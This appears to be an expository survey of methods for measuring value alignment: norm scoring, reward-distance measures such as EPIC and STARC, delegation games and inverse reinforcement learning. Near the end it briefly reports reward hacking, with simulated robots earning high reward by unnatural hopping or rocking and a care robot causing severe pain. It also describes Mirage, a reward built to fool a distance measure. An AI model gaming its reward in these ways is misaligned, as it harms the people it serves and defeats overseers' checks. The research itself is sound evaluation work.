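Sierra and colleagues tried the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to co-operate or defect. Each gets 6 if both co-operate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. The researchers compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6 and nothing from a gain of 3. They sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, with players choosing at random from the available actions.

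The value was equality, defined in four ways. Under the strictest definition, a state is better if the gap between the players' total gains is smaller relative to the larger total. Under the loosest, a state is better if the player's own total is higher, regardless of the gap.

Under the strict definition, the progressive tax scored best whenever one player always made the same choice, while the flat tax tied with no tax. For example, if one player always co-operates and the other chooses at random, they average 3 and 7.5 per round, a gap of 60% of the larger figure. A flat tax cuts both averages by a third, to 2 and 5, so the gap is still 60%. The progressive tax cuts them to 1.5 and 3.5, which narrows the gap to 57%.

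Under the loose definition, the player who always co-operated did best with no tax and worst with the progressive tax. Two people who claim to value equality can therefore rank the same taxes in opposite orders.

### The driving example

Barez and Torr score their two driving norms on safety. A car that always drives slowly stays in the safe state, so its safety doesn't change and the norm scores 0. A car that drives fast when safe can move from safe to unsafe, a change of −0.2, and then from unsafe to an accident, a change of −0.4. Barez and Torr report an average of about −0.22 over four possible paths, so the relative score is about 0.22 in favour of driving slowly.

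They do not list the four paths. The one they describe, from safe to unsafe to accident, averages −0.3. The following set comes close to their result:

| Path | Average change per move |
|---|---|
| safe → safe | 0 |
| safe → unsafe | −0.2 |
| unsafe → accident | −0.4 |
| safe → unsafe → accident | −0.3 |

These average −0.225. The method of Sierra and colleagues divides the total change of −1.2 by the five moves in the same paths, which gives −0.24. But this set of paths is only a guess, and a different set would give a different score. If the car can stay safe for any number of moves, the number of paths is unlimited unless the evaluator fixes their length. Even then, two possible outcomes per move produce over a billion paths of 30 moves. Sierra and colleagues suggest randomly sampling paths of a fixed length.

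The paper's sign convention also conflicts with its example. In one passage, Barez and Torr state that a positive preference means the first state is better. Moving from safe to unsafe would then count as +0.2, and driving fast would score higher than driving slowly. The example works only if a positive number means the later state is better, as it does for Sierra and colleagues.

Barez and Torr do not calculate a score for their second value, efficiency. If they averaged the scores for the two values, driving fast would score higher overall than driving slowly if its efficiency score were more than 0.22 higher.

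### What an average change misses

Because the score measures change, a car that stays safe gets 0, and so does a car that stays in an accident. Both score better than a car that starts safe and becomes slightly unsafe.

Another problem arises if each state has a fixed worth and a preference is simply the difference between two worths. Along a path from state s₀ to state sₙ, the changes add up to

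(w(s₁) − w(s₀)) + (w(s₂) − w(s₁)) + … + (w(sₙ) − w(sₙ₋₁)) = w(sₙ) − w(s₀),

because every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the start and the end matter. The strict definition of equality has this form, so a game in which one player falls far behind and catches up in the last round scores the same as a game in which the players stay level throughout.

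The changes in the driving example are consistent with a worth of 0 for the safe state, −0.2 for the unsafe state and −0.6 for an accident. The table compares the average change with three alternatives that score the states themselves. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) uses the worth of the final state, and mentions the average and the minimum over all visited states as other options.

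| Path | Average change | Final state | Average state | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In an accident throughout | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| safe → unsafe → safe | 0 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.2 |
| safe → unsafe → accident | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.27 | −0.6 |
| Eight safe moves, then unsafe, then accident | −0.06 | −0.6 | −0.07 | −0.6 |

In the last row, eight uneventful moves before the crash shrink the average change from −0.3 to −0.06, although the crash is just as bad. The final state shows the crash in full but not the near miss in the third row. The average state reflects both but gives them almost the same score. The worst state gives them clearly different scores, but would give one near miss the same score as a hundred. An evaluator who cares about both near misses and crashes may therefore need to report more than one of these numbers.

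The loose definition of equality divides each gain by the player's new total, so its preferences are not differences in worth. A player whose total rises from 10 to 20 in one move scores 0.5, but one who goes from 10 to 15 and then to 20 scores 0.33 + 0.25 = 0.58. The intermediate moves therefore affect the sum, but so does how finely the evaluator divides time into moves.

### Probabilities and discounting

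Both versions of the formula treat likely and unlikely events the same. Barez and Torr give probabilities for their driving example but do not use them in the calculation. Driving fast makes a safe car unsafe with probability 0.8, and an unsafe car has an accident with probability 0.6. Suppose the car otherwise stays in the same state and drives fast for two moves. The last column shows what happens if better brakes reduce the probability of an accident from 0.6 to 0.001.

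| Path | Total change | Probability | Probability with better brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe → safe → safe | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| safe → safe → unsafe | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| safe → unsafe → unsafe | −0.2 | 0.32 | 0.7992 |
| safe → unsafe → accident | −0.6 | 0.48 | 0.0008 |

With equal weights, the score is −0.125 per move with either the old brakes or the better new ones. Weighting each path by its probability gives −0.192 with the old brakes and −0.096 with the new ones. The probabilities also affect the other norm. A car that drives slowly stays safe with probability 0.9. If it becomes unsafe the rest of the time, its expected change on the first move is −0.02 instead of 0.

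Both papers describe equal weighting as a simplification and suggest weighting each path by its probability instead. An evaluator who simulates the car's behaviour gets these weights automatically, because likely paths turn up more often in the sample. The remaining difficulty is that a rare accident contributes very little to an average, however severe it is.

Discounting is a standard way to deal with long paths. It multiplies each successive change by a further factor, such as 0.9, and adds up the results without dividing by the length of the path. The path from safe to unsafe to accident then scores −0.2 − 0.36 = −0.56, and uneventful moves after the crash no longer dilute this score. A near miss scores −0.2 + 0.18 = −0.02, so it no longer cancels out completely. But a crash on the tenth move counts for less than half as much as a crash on the second. Sierra and colleagues suggest that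 evaluators may instead want to give more weight to states in the distant future, because these may matter more.

### Searching for the best norms

Once a norm has a score, a computer can search for the norm that scores highest. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, did this for a simulated society that collects and redistributes taxes. The original method averages the changes along each path, but they scored only the final state, reasoning that norms are only as good as the outcomes they produce. Both methods rank the norms in the same order if all paths have the same starting state and length and preferences are differences in worth, because the average change is then the final worth minus a constant, divided by another constant.

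Their longer paper from 2022 defines alignment with a value as the expected score of the final state on that value. It models a society of 200 agents with random initial wealth between 0 and 100, 10 of whom always try to evade tax. Twelve numbers define the norms: a tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth, each fifth's share of the redistributed money, the probability of catching an evader, and the fine. The score for equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. The paper takes fairness to mean that evaders end up poor, and scores it as 2 × the share of evaders who are in the poorest fifth − 1.

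Montes and Sierra used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best-scoring candidates to produce new ones. They scored each candidate on 500 simulated paths of ten moves and ran separate searches for four targets.

| Target of the search | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (norms that leave everyone's wealth unchanged) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
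| Equality multiplied by fairness | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The best norms for equality made everyone's wealth nearly the same, but only about 36% of evaders ended up in the poorest fifth, which gives a fairness score of −0.28. Most evaders became the richest people in the society. Montes and Sierra conclude that equality and fairness are very incompatible under these norms. Yet fairness is even lower, at −0.59, if nobody's wealth changes, so the same norms would have counted as improving fairness if the score had measured change. Reporting both the starting level and the score avoids this confusion.

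How the values are combined determines which norms score highest. Under the average that Barez and Torr use, the norms in the fourth row would score higher (0.795) than those in the last row (0.74). Someone who wants neither value to fall too low would choose the last row instead.

A search can also exploit whatever the definition of a value leaves out. The fairness score depends only on where evaders end up. The norms that score best on fairness take 72% and 66% of the wealth of the two richest groups at every step and return most of the money to the middle. They take this much because evaders who escape detection rise into the richest groups. These norms push nearly all evaders to the bottom, but they also make many law-abiding agents poorer, which does not affect the score.

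To find out which norms are responsible for a result, Montes and Sierra calculate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. A norm's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it, across every possible order of adding the norms. For equality, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 total improvement. For fairness, redistribution applies to everyone but still contributes 0.45, about as much as catching evaders (0.46) or fining them (0.42).

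These results come from a toy society whose members cannot change their behaviour in response to the norms. Evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, even at a tax rate of 72%. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how agents make decisions. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) use evolutionary algorithms to find norms that serve several values at once in a society whose agents differ from one another.

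### Getting the preferences from people

Barez and Torr state that nobody had tested their method empirically, and propose applying it to survey data such as the European Values Study. Later researchers have mostly used simulations. One project has tried to obtain the preferences from people who make the decisions in practice, which takes a lot of work.

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, wanted to define four values in medical ethics: benefiting the patient, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice. Their discussions with three hospital doctors over several months in 2023 and 2024 produced equations for benefit and harm. These compare the patient's condition before and after treatment, using variables such as pain, frailty and expected survival. The researchers still had to decide how to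 score and combine the variables. Because any answer would have reflected the views of only three people, they designed a questionnaire for a larger group of doctors and nurses.

Autonomy did not fit the before-and-after method. Misinforming a patient is wrong even if the treatment succeeds, so comparing the patient's condition before and after treatment would not reveal the wrong. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead suggest checking whether the doctor followed certain duties, such as informing the patient and respecting the patient's wishes, and adding up the results with weights. They had not yet identified the duties for justice. The before-and-after method has the same problem with cars. If a car runs a red light on an empty road, it is safe before and after, so the change is 0. An evaluator could add "has run a red light" to the description of the state, but would first have to know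 that this breach matters.

A later paper, *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025), treats a hospital's treatment rules as norms. Its algorithm learns from labelled cases how far each action promotes or harms each value on the scale from −1 to 1. To account for uncertain outcomes, it estimates the expected score for a given patient. It keeps the four values separate instead of averaging them. The clinician chooses from every action for which no alternative scores at least as high on all four values and higher on at least one. The paper leaves the analysis of real hospital protocols to future work.

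Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each state and action a reward for each value and score a path by adding up these rewards, so a car that stays in an accident can lose points at every step. They also include the probabilities of different outcomes. So far they have tested the method in two simulations, of firefighting and route choice, and they plan to check how well the model represents people's judgements in real situations.

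They combine the values using weights. In their example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the motorway scores higher. But such totals depend on the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out. Measuring fuel in units twice as large would halve the sustainability scores to −1.0 and −0.6. The totals would then be −4.6 and −4.8, and the city route would score higher with the same weights. Sierra and colleagues put every value on a scale from −1 to 1, which fixes the range, but someone still has to decide whether 0.1 of safety is worth as much as 0.1 of efficiency.

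## Measuring the distance between two goals

Changing the unit of fuel consumption can change which route scores higher for a driver, even if her weights stay the same. Units cause similar problems when an evaluator compares two whole goals, such as a person's reward function and a car's. The obvious measure, the size of the difference between the two sets of rewards, is a poor guide to whether the goals conflict.

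### Differences that do not matter

Suppose a person values three options at 1, 0 and −1, while a system values them at 8, 5 and 2. The system's values are the person's values tripled, with 5 added to each, so the two agree about every choice, including choices between gambles, even though their numbers differ by 7, 5 and 3. A second system values the options at −1, 0 and 1. Its numbers differ from the person's by only 2, 0 and 2, but it ranks the options in the opposite order. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that the straight-line distance between two reward functions can be arbitrarily large when they rank all policies identically, and arbitrarily small when they rank them in opposite orders.

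When a system collects rewards over many steps, potential shaping is harmless too. It gives each state a number, called its potential Φ, and changes the reward for each move:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Here γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Developers use shaping to speed up training by rewarding progress toward the goal.

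For example, suppose a car is either at home, with a potential of 0, or at a junction, with a potential of 4, and γ is 0.9. Driving to the junction earns an extra 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6. Driving home loses 4, or 3.6 after one step of discounting, so a round trip gains nothing. If the car stays at the junction, it loses 0.4 on every later step, which also adds up to 3.6 after discounting. Over an unlimited future, the discounted extra rewards always add up to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the car does. If the car instead received a plain bonus of 3.6 for reaching the junction, it could collect the bonus repeatedly by driving back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any addition other than potential shaping can change the best policy for some reward function and some environment.

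A measure should therefore return zero for two reward functions that differ only in these harmless ways. A pseudometric can do this because, unlike an ordinary distance, it can be zero between different objects. It keeps the other properties of a distance: each object is at distance zero from itself, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and going through a third object is never shorter than going directly.

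The measure should also predict regret, which is how much value a system loses, by the reference standard, when it follows one policy instead of a better one. If the best route is worth 10 to a passenger and the car takes one worth 7, the regret is 3.

An evaluator could estimate regret by training a system on the second goal and watching what it does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object that this takes a lot of computation, cannot show whether bad behaviour comes from a bad goal or from failed training, and tests the goal in only one environment. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. If A becomes unreachable after release, the system goes to C, which the user likes least.

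### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions without training anything. It begins by removing any potential shaping. For a move from state s to state s′, it replaces the reward with

reward for the move + γ × average reward from s′ − average reward from s − γ × overall average reward.

The averages cover all states and actions, with weights the evaluator chooses. In the car example, shaping alone gives 0 for staying at home, 3.6 for driving to the junction, −4 for driving back and −0.4 for staying at the junction. With equal weights, the average is 1.8 from home, −2.2 from the junction and −0.2 overall. The adjusted reward for driving to the junction is 3.6 + 0.9 × (−2.2) − 1.8 − 0.9 × (−0.2) = 0. The other three actions also come to 0, so the adjustment has removed the shaping.

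EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a set of moves called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale and added constants, so this step also normalises the rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent goals and 1 for opposite ones.

A small EPIC distance limits the regret from following the best policy for one goal when the other goal is the standard. Gleave and colleagues prove that this regret is at most

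16 × K × size of the standard's rewards × EPIC distance ÷ (1 − γ).

K is at least 1, and it is larger if the coverage distribution contains too few of the moves the best policies make. The bound holds even in environments the evaluator has never seen, provided coverage is adequate. But the bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, it exceeds the largest possible loss once the distance passes 1/8, even when K is 1.

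The distance did better in practice than this bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in PointMaze, a simulation in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They used four reward functions that algorithms had learned from synthetic data and a fifth, Mirage, that they had designed to defeat the measure. They trained policies on each and scored them by the true reward, both in the original maze and with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better.

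| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true reward | Score in the original maze | Score with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
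| Mirage | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned functions, a small distance went with a good score in both mazes. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The coverage distribution in the table comes from random movement, which rarely reaches that spot, so the distance is only 0.02. With a mixture of random and expert movement, the distance rises to 0.40. An evaluator who doesn't know where a reward function is wrong therefore needs a coverage distribution that includes every plausible move.

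### STARC

EPIC ignores the probability of each outcome of an action so that its measurements apply to more than one environment. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of measures from Skalse and colleagues, uses these probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a green light or a red light with equal probability. A reward of 10 for green and 0 for red then has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for either, so the difference between them should not count towards the distance.

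A STARC measure first replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all the functions that differ from it only by potential shaping or by redistributing reward among the possible outcomes of an action. It then divides each representative by its size and measures the distance between the two scaled functions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version that chooses the smallest representative and halves the straight-line distance, so the value lies between 0 and 1. The value is 0 exactly when the two goals rank all policies in the same order.

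Skalse and colleagues ask two things of such a measure. Suppose a system replaces one policy with another that is at least as good by its own goal. A measure is sound if, for some constant U, the person's loss from any such change is at most

U × (best total the person could get − worst total) × distance.

A distance measure is sound if a small distance guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. It is complete if low worst-case regret requires a small distance. Formally, completeness means that, for some positive constant L, at least one change in behaviour does not lower the expected score on the AI's goal but lowers the expected score on the person's goal by at least L × range × distance, where the range is the gap between the best and worst achievable expected scores on the person's goal. Every STARC measure is both sound and complete, and any two measures with both properties agree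 up to constant factors. But the constants can depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 does not correspond to a fixed loss.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. To see why it is not sound, suppose a car chooses between the left and right lanes at every junction, and the next light is equally likely to be green or red in either lane. One reward function gives 100 for green, −100 for red, 1 for the left lane and −1 for the right. The other gives the same rewards for the lights but swaps those for the lanes. The car cannot influence the lights, so maximising the two reward functions requires opposite behaviour. But because the rewards for the lights are much larger than those for the lanes, the correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01, whereas the STARC distance is 1.

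EPIC's own regret bound still holds here, but it depends on the size of the rewards, about 100, so it permits a loss of at least 16 per move when the most anyone can lose is 2. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss matters in proportion to what the person could have gained or lost, so their definition uses that range instead of the size of the rewards.

The example also shows why someone might want EPIC, which can be computed without knowing the environment. In a town where the left lane always led to a green light and the right lane to a red one, both reward functions would favour the left lane, so a distance near zero would be correct. STARC is the better measure when the environment is known.

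Completeness also depends on the environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because all policies perform equally well where actions have no effect. A STARC measure avoids this problem because the evaluator computes it for a particular environment, and it equals 0 when all policies perform equally well there.

### Tests of STARC

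Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, and a STARC measure with the same type of normalisation and distance reached 0.856. Replacing straight-line distances with sums of absolute differences raised this to 0.873. Eight of the ten best measures were STARC measures. The details of normalisation also mattered, since one poorly chosen variant of EPIC had a correlation of only 0.052. However, the researchers considered regret only for optimal policies, so they did not test the broader guarantee.

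A second experiment used Reacher, a continuous simulation of a robot arm that reaches for a target. The researchers had to estimate the distances from samples, and they did not halve them, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. The estimates put the rewards in the expected order, from closest to furthest: a shaped version of the true reward (0.90), a reward with an additional, less valuable target (1.26), a random reward (1.38) and the opposite of the true reward (1.71). But the shaped version is equivalent to the true reward, so it should have scored exactly 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which becomes positive because the calculation uses absolute values. An evaluator could use estimates like these to rank reward functions, but with a pass mark of 0.5 they would have wrongly rejected the shaped version.

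### Three actions

In an example with one state and three actions, a person values the actions at (1, 0, −1) and a system values them at (1, −1, 0), so the first action is best for both. With one state, potential shaping can only add a constant, and subtracting the average removes it. Both averages are already 0. Dividing each set of values by its length, √2, gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). The straight-line distance between these is 1, and the STARC distance is half of that, 0.5. The correlation between the two sets is also 0.5, so the EPIC distance is √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5.

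The table compares this system with four others. The last column gives the person's loss if the system takes the action it likes best.

| System's values | Straight-line distance before adjustment | EPIC and STARC distance | System's best action | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5, 2) | 9.11 | 0 | first | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.5 | first | 0 |
| (8, 2, 5) | 9.43 | 0.5 | first | 0 |
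| (0, 1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.5 | second | 1 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 2.83 | 1 | third | 2 |

The values in the third row are three times those in the second row, plus 5. This greatly increases the unadjusted distance but leaves the EPIC and STARC distances at 0.5.

The distance is 0.5 even though the best action is the same, because the measure compares all pairs of policies, not only the best ones. The person prefers the second action to the third, and the system prefers the third to the second. Suppose the system switches from choosing between the first two actions with a coin toss to always taking the third. Both policies are worth 0 to the system, but the value for the person falls from 0.5 to −1. This loss of 1.5 is 75% of the range between the person's best and worst outcomes, and is the largest that such a change can cause.

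A distance of 0.5 exaggerates the danger from a system that always finds and takes its best action, because such a system would never cause the loss. This worst case can still matter because training often stops before a system reaches its best policy, and actions can become unavailable after release.

The fourth row shows a different limitation. That system prefers the second action, which leaves the person worse off by half the range even when the system works perfectly, yet its distance is also 0.5. If an evaluator needs to know whether the system will choose what the person likes best, they have to check that separately.

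The scale is easy to misread. Two reward functions with no correlation have a distance of 0.71, not 0.5, and Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as very large.

Distances can detect differences in penalty size that rankings miss, but they may understate them. An agent would accept very different risks of crashing under the two reward functions that differed only in the crash penalty (−10 or −10,000). Yet treating arriving, staying parked and crashing as three actions gives a distance of only 0.26 between the two functions. Raising the larger penalty to a million would leave the distance at 0.26, because normalisation removes most of the increase.

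### Several people and their agents

Two self-driving cars can get in each other's way even if each shares its own passenger's goal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which several people each hand over all decisions to their own agent. Its approach separates the reasons why people may be disappointed, unlike a score for conflict in a whole population.

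In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront road is worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. Each cell gives the value to car 1, then to car 2.

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
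| Car 1 takes the beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Individual alignment compares an agent's values with those of the person it represents. For each set of values, the evaluator subtracts a constant and divides the result by its size. The score is 1 minus half the distance between the two normalised sets. If the constant is the set's average and the size is its straight-line length after subtraction, the person and system in the three-action example score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A car whose passenger actually prefers the beachfront would score poorly on this measure, however well it drove.

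Individual capability measures how well an agent pursues its own goal, given what the others do. It puts the agent's result on a scale from 0, the worst result available to it, to 1, the best. If car 2 takes the motorway, car 1 can get between 2 and 3. If car 1 then takes the motorway 70% of the time, it averages 2.7, so its capability is 0.7.

Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' goals are. It compares each agent's normalised values with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. The score is 1 if all the agents have the same preferences. For the two cars it is about 0.35, because each prefers to be the only car on the motorway.

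Collective capability measures how well the agents overcome such conflicts. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two selfish but competent cars both take it and average 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4. Cars that average 3.5 have a collective capability of 0.5. If the individual cars are less competent, the evaluator measures from a lower starting point, the worst result that selfish cars of that competence could produce.

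Sourbut and colleagues prove that any game can be altered to give any one of these four measures any value between 0 and 1 while leaving the other three unchanged. This is easiest to see for individual alignment. The other measures depend only on the cars' values and behaviour, so changing what the passengers want changes only individual alignment. The rest of the proof uses a similar separation, because alignment depends on the values in the game and capability depends on how the agents play it. The four measures may still be related in practice. Better planning software, for example, might improve both kinds of capability.

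The measures also give an upper bound on how far the people's average result falls short of the best possible. One part of the bound grows as individual alignment falls, and another grows as the agents become less capable, individually or collectively. The rest covers differences in how strongly people and their agents care about outcomes. Collective alignment among the people instead limits the gap between the best average they can achieve and the average if everyone could have their favourite outcome at once.

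The remainder matters even when individual alignment and both kinds of capability are perfect. Suppose both passengers agree with their cars, but everything matters ten times as much to passenger 1. Individual alignment is still 1, because normalisation removes the factor of ten. By the cars' own values, the average is 4 whichever car gets the motorway. For the passengers, the average is 31 if car 1 gets it and 13 if car 2 does. Perfect scores therefore guarantee only that no other arrangement would help one person without hurting another. To do better, the agents need to know how to compare one person's gains with another's, a comparison Arrow refused to make.

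Sourbut and colleagues tested the measures on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, and at each step generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The people's average result rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability. They attributed this to how easy it is to co-ordinate in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser.

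They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, an evaluator has to compare what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved, but agents with fixed abilities may never show those other outcomes. The evaluator also needs to observe the agents acting alone and together. None of these experiments involved real people or deployed systems.

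### Writing both goals down

All these measures require both goals as numbers, and the evaluator often has only some of those numbers. EPIC's averages, for instance, need rewards for moves that may never occur. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time makes fewer than 400. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) had earlier pointed out that EPIC may evaluate a learned reward function on moves unlike any in its training data, where the function's outputs are unreliable. The paper proposes DARD, a measure that uses moves closer to physically possible ones.

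Nyanhongo and colleagues found that DARD is still sensitive to missing moves, and added further averages to EPIC's adjustment to reduce the errors this causes. They tested the new measure in settings ranging from grids to the strategy game StarCraft II and a set of hospital records. Compared with earlier measures, it gave greater similarity between reward functions inferred from the same agent's behaviour, and less between those inferred from different agents. This helps tell agents apart, but does not show that any inferred goal was correct. They also criticised STARC measures that estimate the long-term value of each state, because this can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid.

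If nobody knows the right reward function, more data about another one does not help measure the distance between them. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers these distances particularly suitable when the true rewards are available. Simulations meet this condition. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to check reward models that judge a robot's progress from images. Additional training brought these models closer to the simulator's reward in every environment tested.

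Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest collecting a large set of human data once and learning a stand-in from it. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a new reward function is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the new function is within 0.15 of the true reward. But someone still has to establish that the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward. They also suggest grouping reward functions learned by different methods or from different data, since a larger group is more likely to be correct. A group's size is weak evidence if the methods share a mistaken assumption or the data share an error.

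Even a simulator's official reward may not be what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines policies trained on rewards that language models wrote for simulated robots. On two tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned over 75% of the official reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, though at one point it pressed hard enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both authors of the paper, rated the behaviour, but the scripts show that the official reward was at fault. A learned reward function at distance zero from the official reward would have the same fault, despite its perfect score on the distance measure.

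People do not come with a reward function. To write one for a passenger, an evaluator would first have to decide whether it should represent her instructions, her informed preferences or her interests, and then assign a number to every relevant outcome, including ones the passenger has never considered.

A trained language model has no written reward function to put into the formula. An evaluator could instead compare two of the reward models used in training, which assign numbers to answers, by treating a prompt as the state and the possible answers as actions, as in the three-action example. But this compares only the training signals, and a language model may not have learned the goal that its training rewarded.

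An evaluator can try to fill either gap by inferring a reward function from behaviour. But Skalse and Abate prove that even very small errors in the assumptions linking goals to behaviour can lead to a large STARC distance between the inferred reward function and the true one.

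## Inferring a system's goals from its choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main method for inferring a reward function from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with a policy and looking for a reward function that would explain it. An evaluator could apply it to people to obtain a reference standard, or to an AI system to infer its goal.

### From choices to rewards

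The evaluator observes some choices, assumes a rule that links choices to goals, and solves for rewards that would produce those choices under that rule. The simplest rule is that the chooser always takes the best action. Another common rule, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes but makes worse ones less likely. It sets the probability of each action in proportion to e^(β × value of the action), where a higher β means the chooser picks better actions more reliably.

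Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 73 trips out of 100 and the coast road on the other 27. Under the Boltzmann rule, β times the difference in value between the two routes equals the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. If β is 1, the motorway is worth about 1 more to her than the coast road.

Many goals can fit the same choices, even when the assumed rule linking goals to choices is right. Some differ only in harmless ways, such as scale or potential shaping. But if a chooser always takes the best action, her choices don't show how she ranks the others, so values of (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) for three actions fit equally well. A reward function that gives 0 to everything also fits, because every action is then equally good.

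Occasional mistakes make a person's goal easier to infer. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule sometimes takes her second and third choices, and takes the second more often than the third. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that an evaluator with unlimited observations, who also knows the environment and her discount factor, can work out how her goal ranks all policies. The paper also cites earlier proofs that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the motorway closes, for example, the driver's next choice shows which of the remaining roads she likes best.

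### A rational agent and its opposite

These results assume that the evaluator knows how the chooser turns goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where the evaluator has to infer this too. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into a policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

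Suppose a driver always takes a safe road instead of an icy one. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for the safe road | Reward for the icy road | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the road with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | safe |
| Takes the road with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | safe |
| Takes the safe road whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | safe |

One driver wants to avoid the ice and reliably succeeds, while another wants to drive on the ice and fails every time. They would act alike in every situation, because reversing both the rewards and the planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, leaves the behaviour unchanged. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the evaluator may choose the planner freely.

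The difference matters once someone uses the inferred goal. If a manufacturer trained a competent car on the second driver's rewards, the car would take the icy road every time. The STARC distance between the two goals is 1, the maximum.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Changing the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, so their programs are about equally long.

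The third explanation, in which the driver has no goal, may even be the simplest. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the third contains almost nothing more. A realistic explanation must also describe the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

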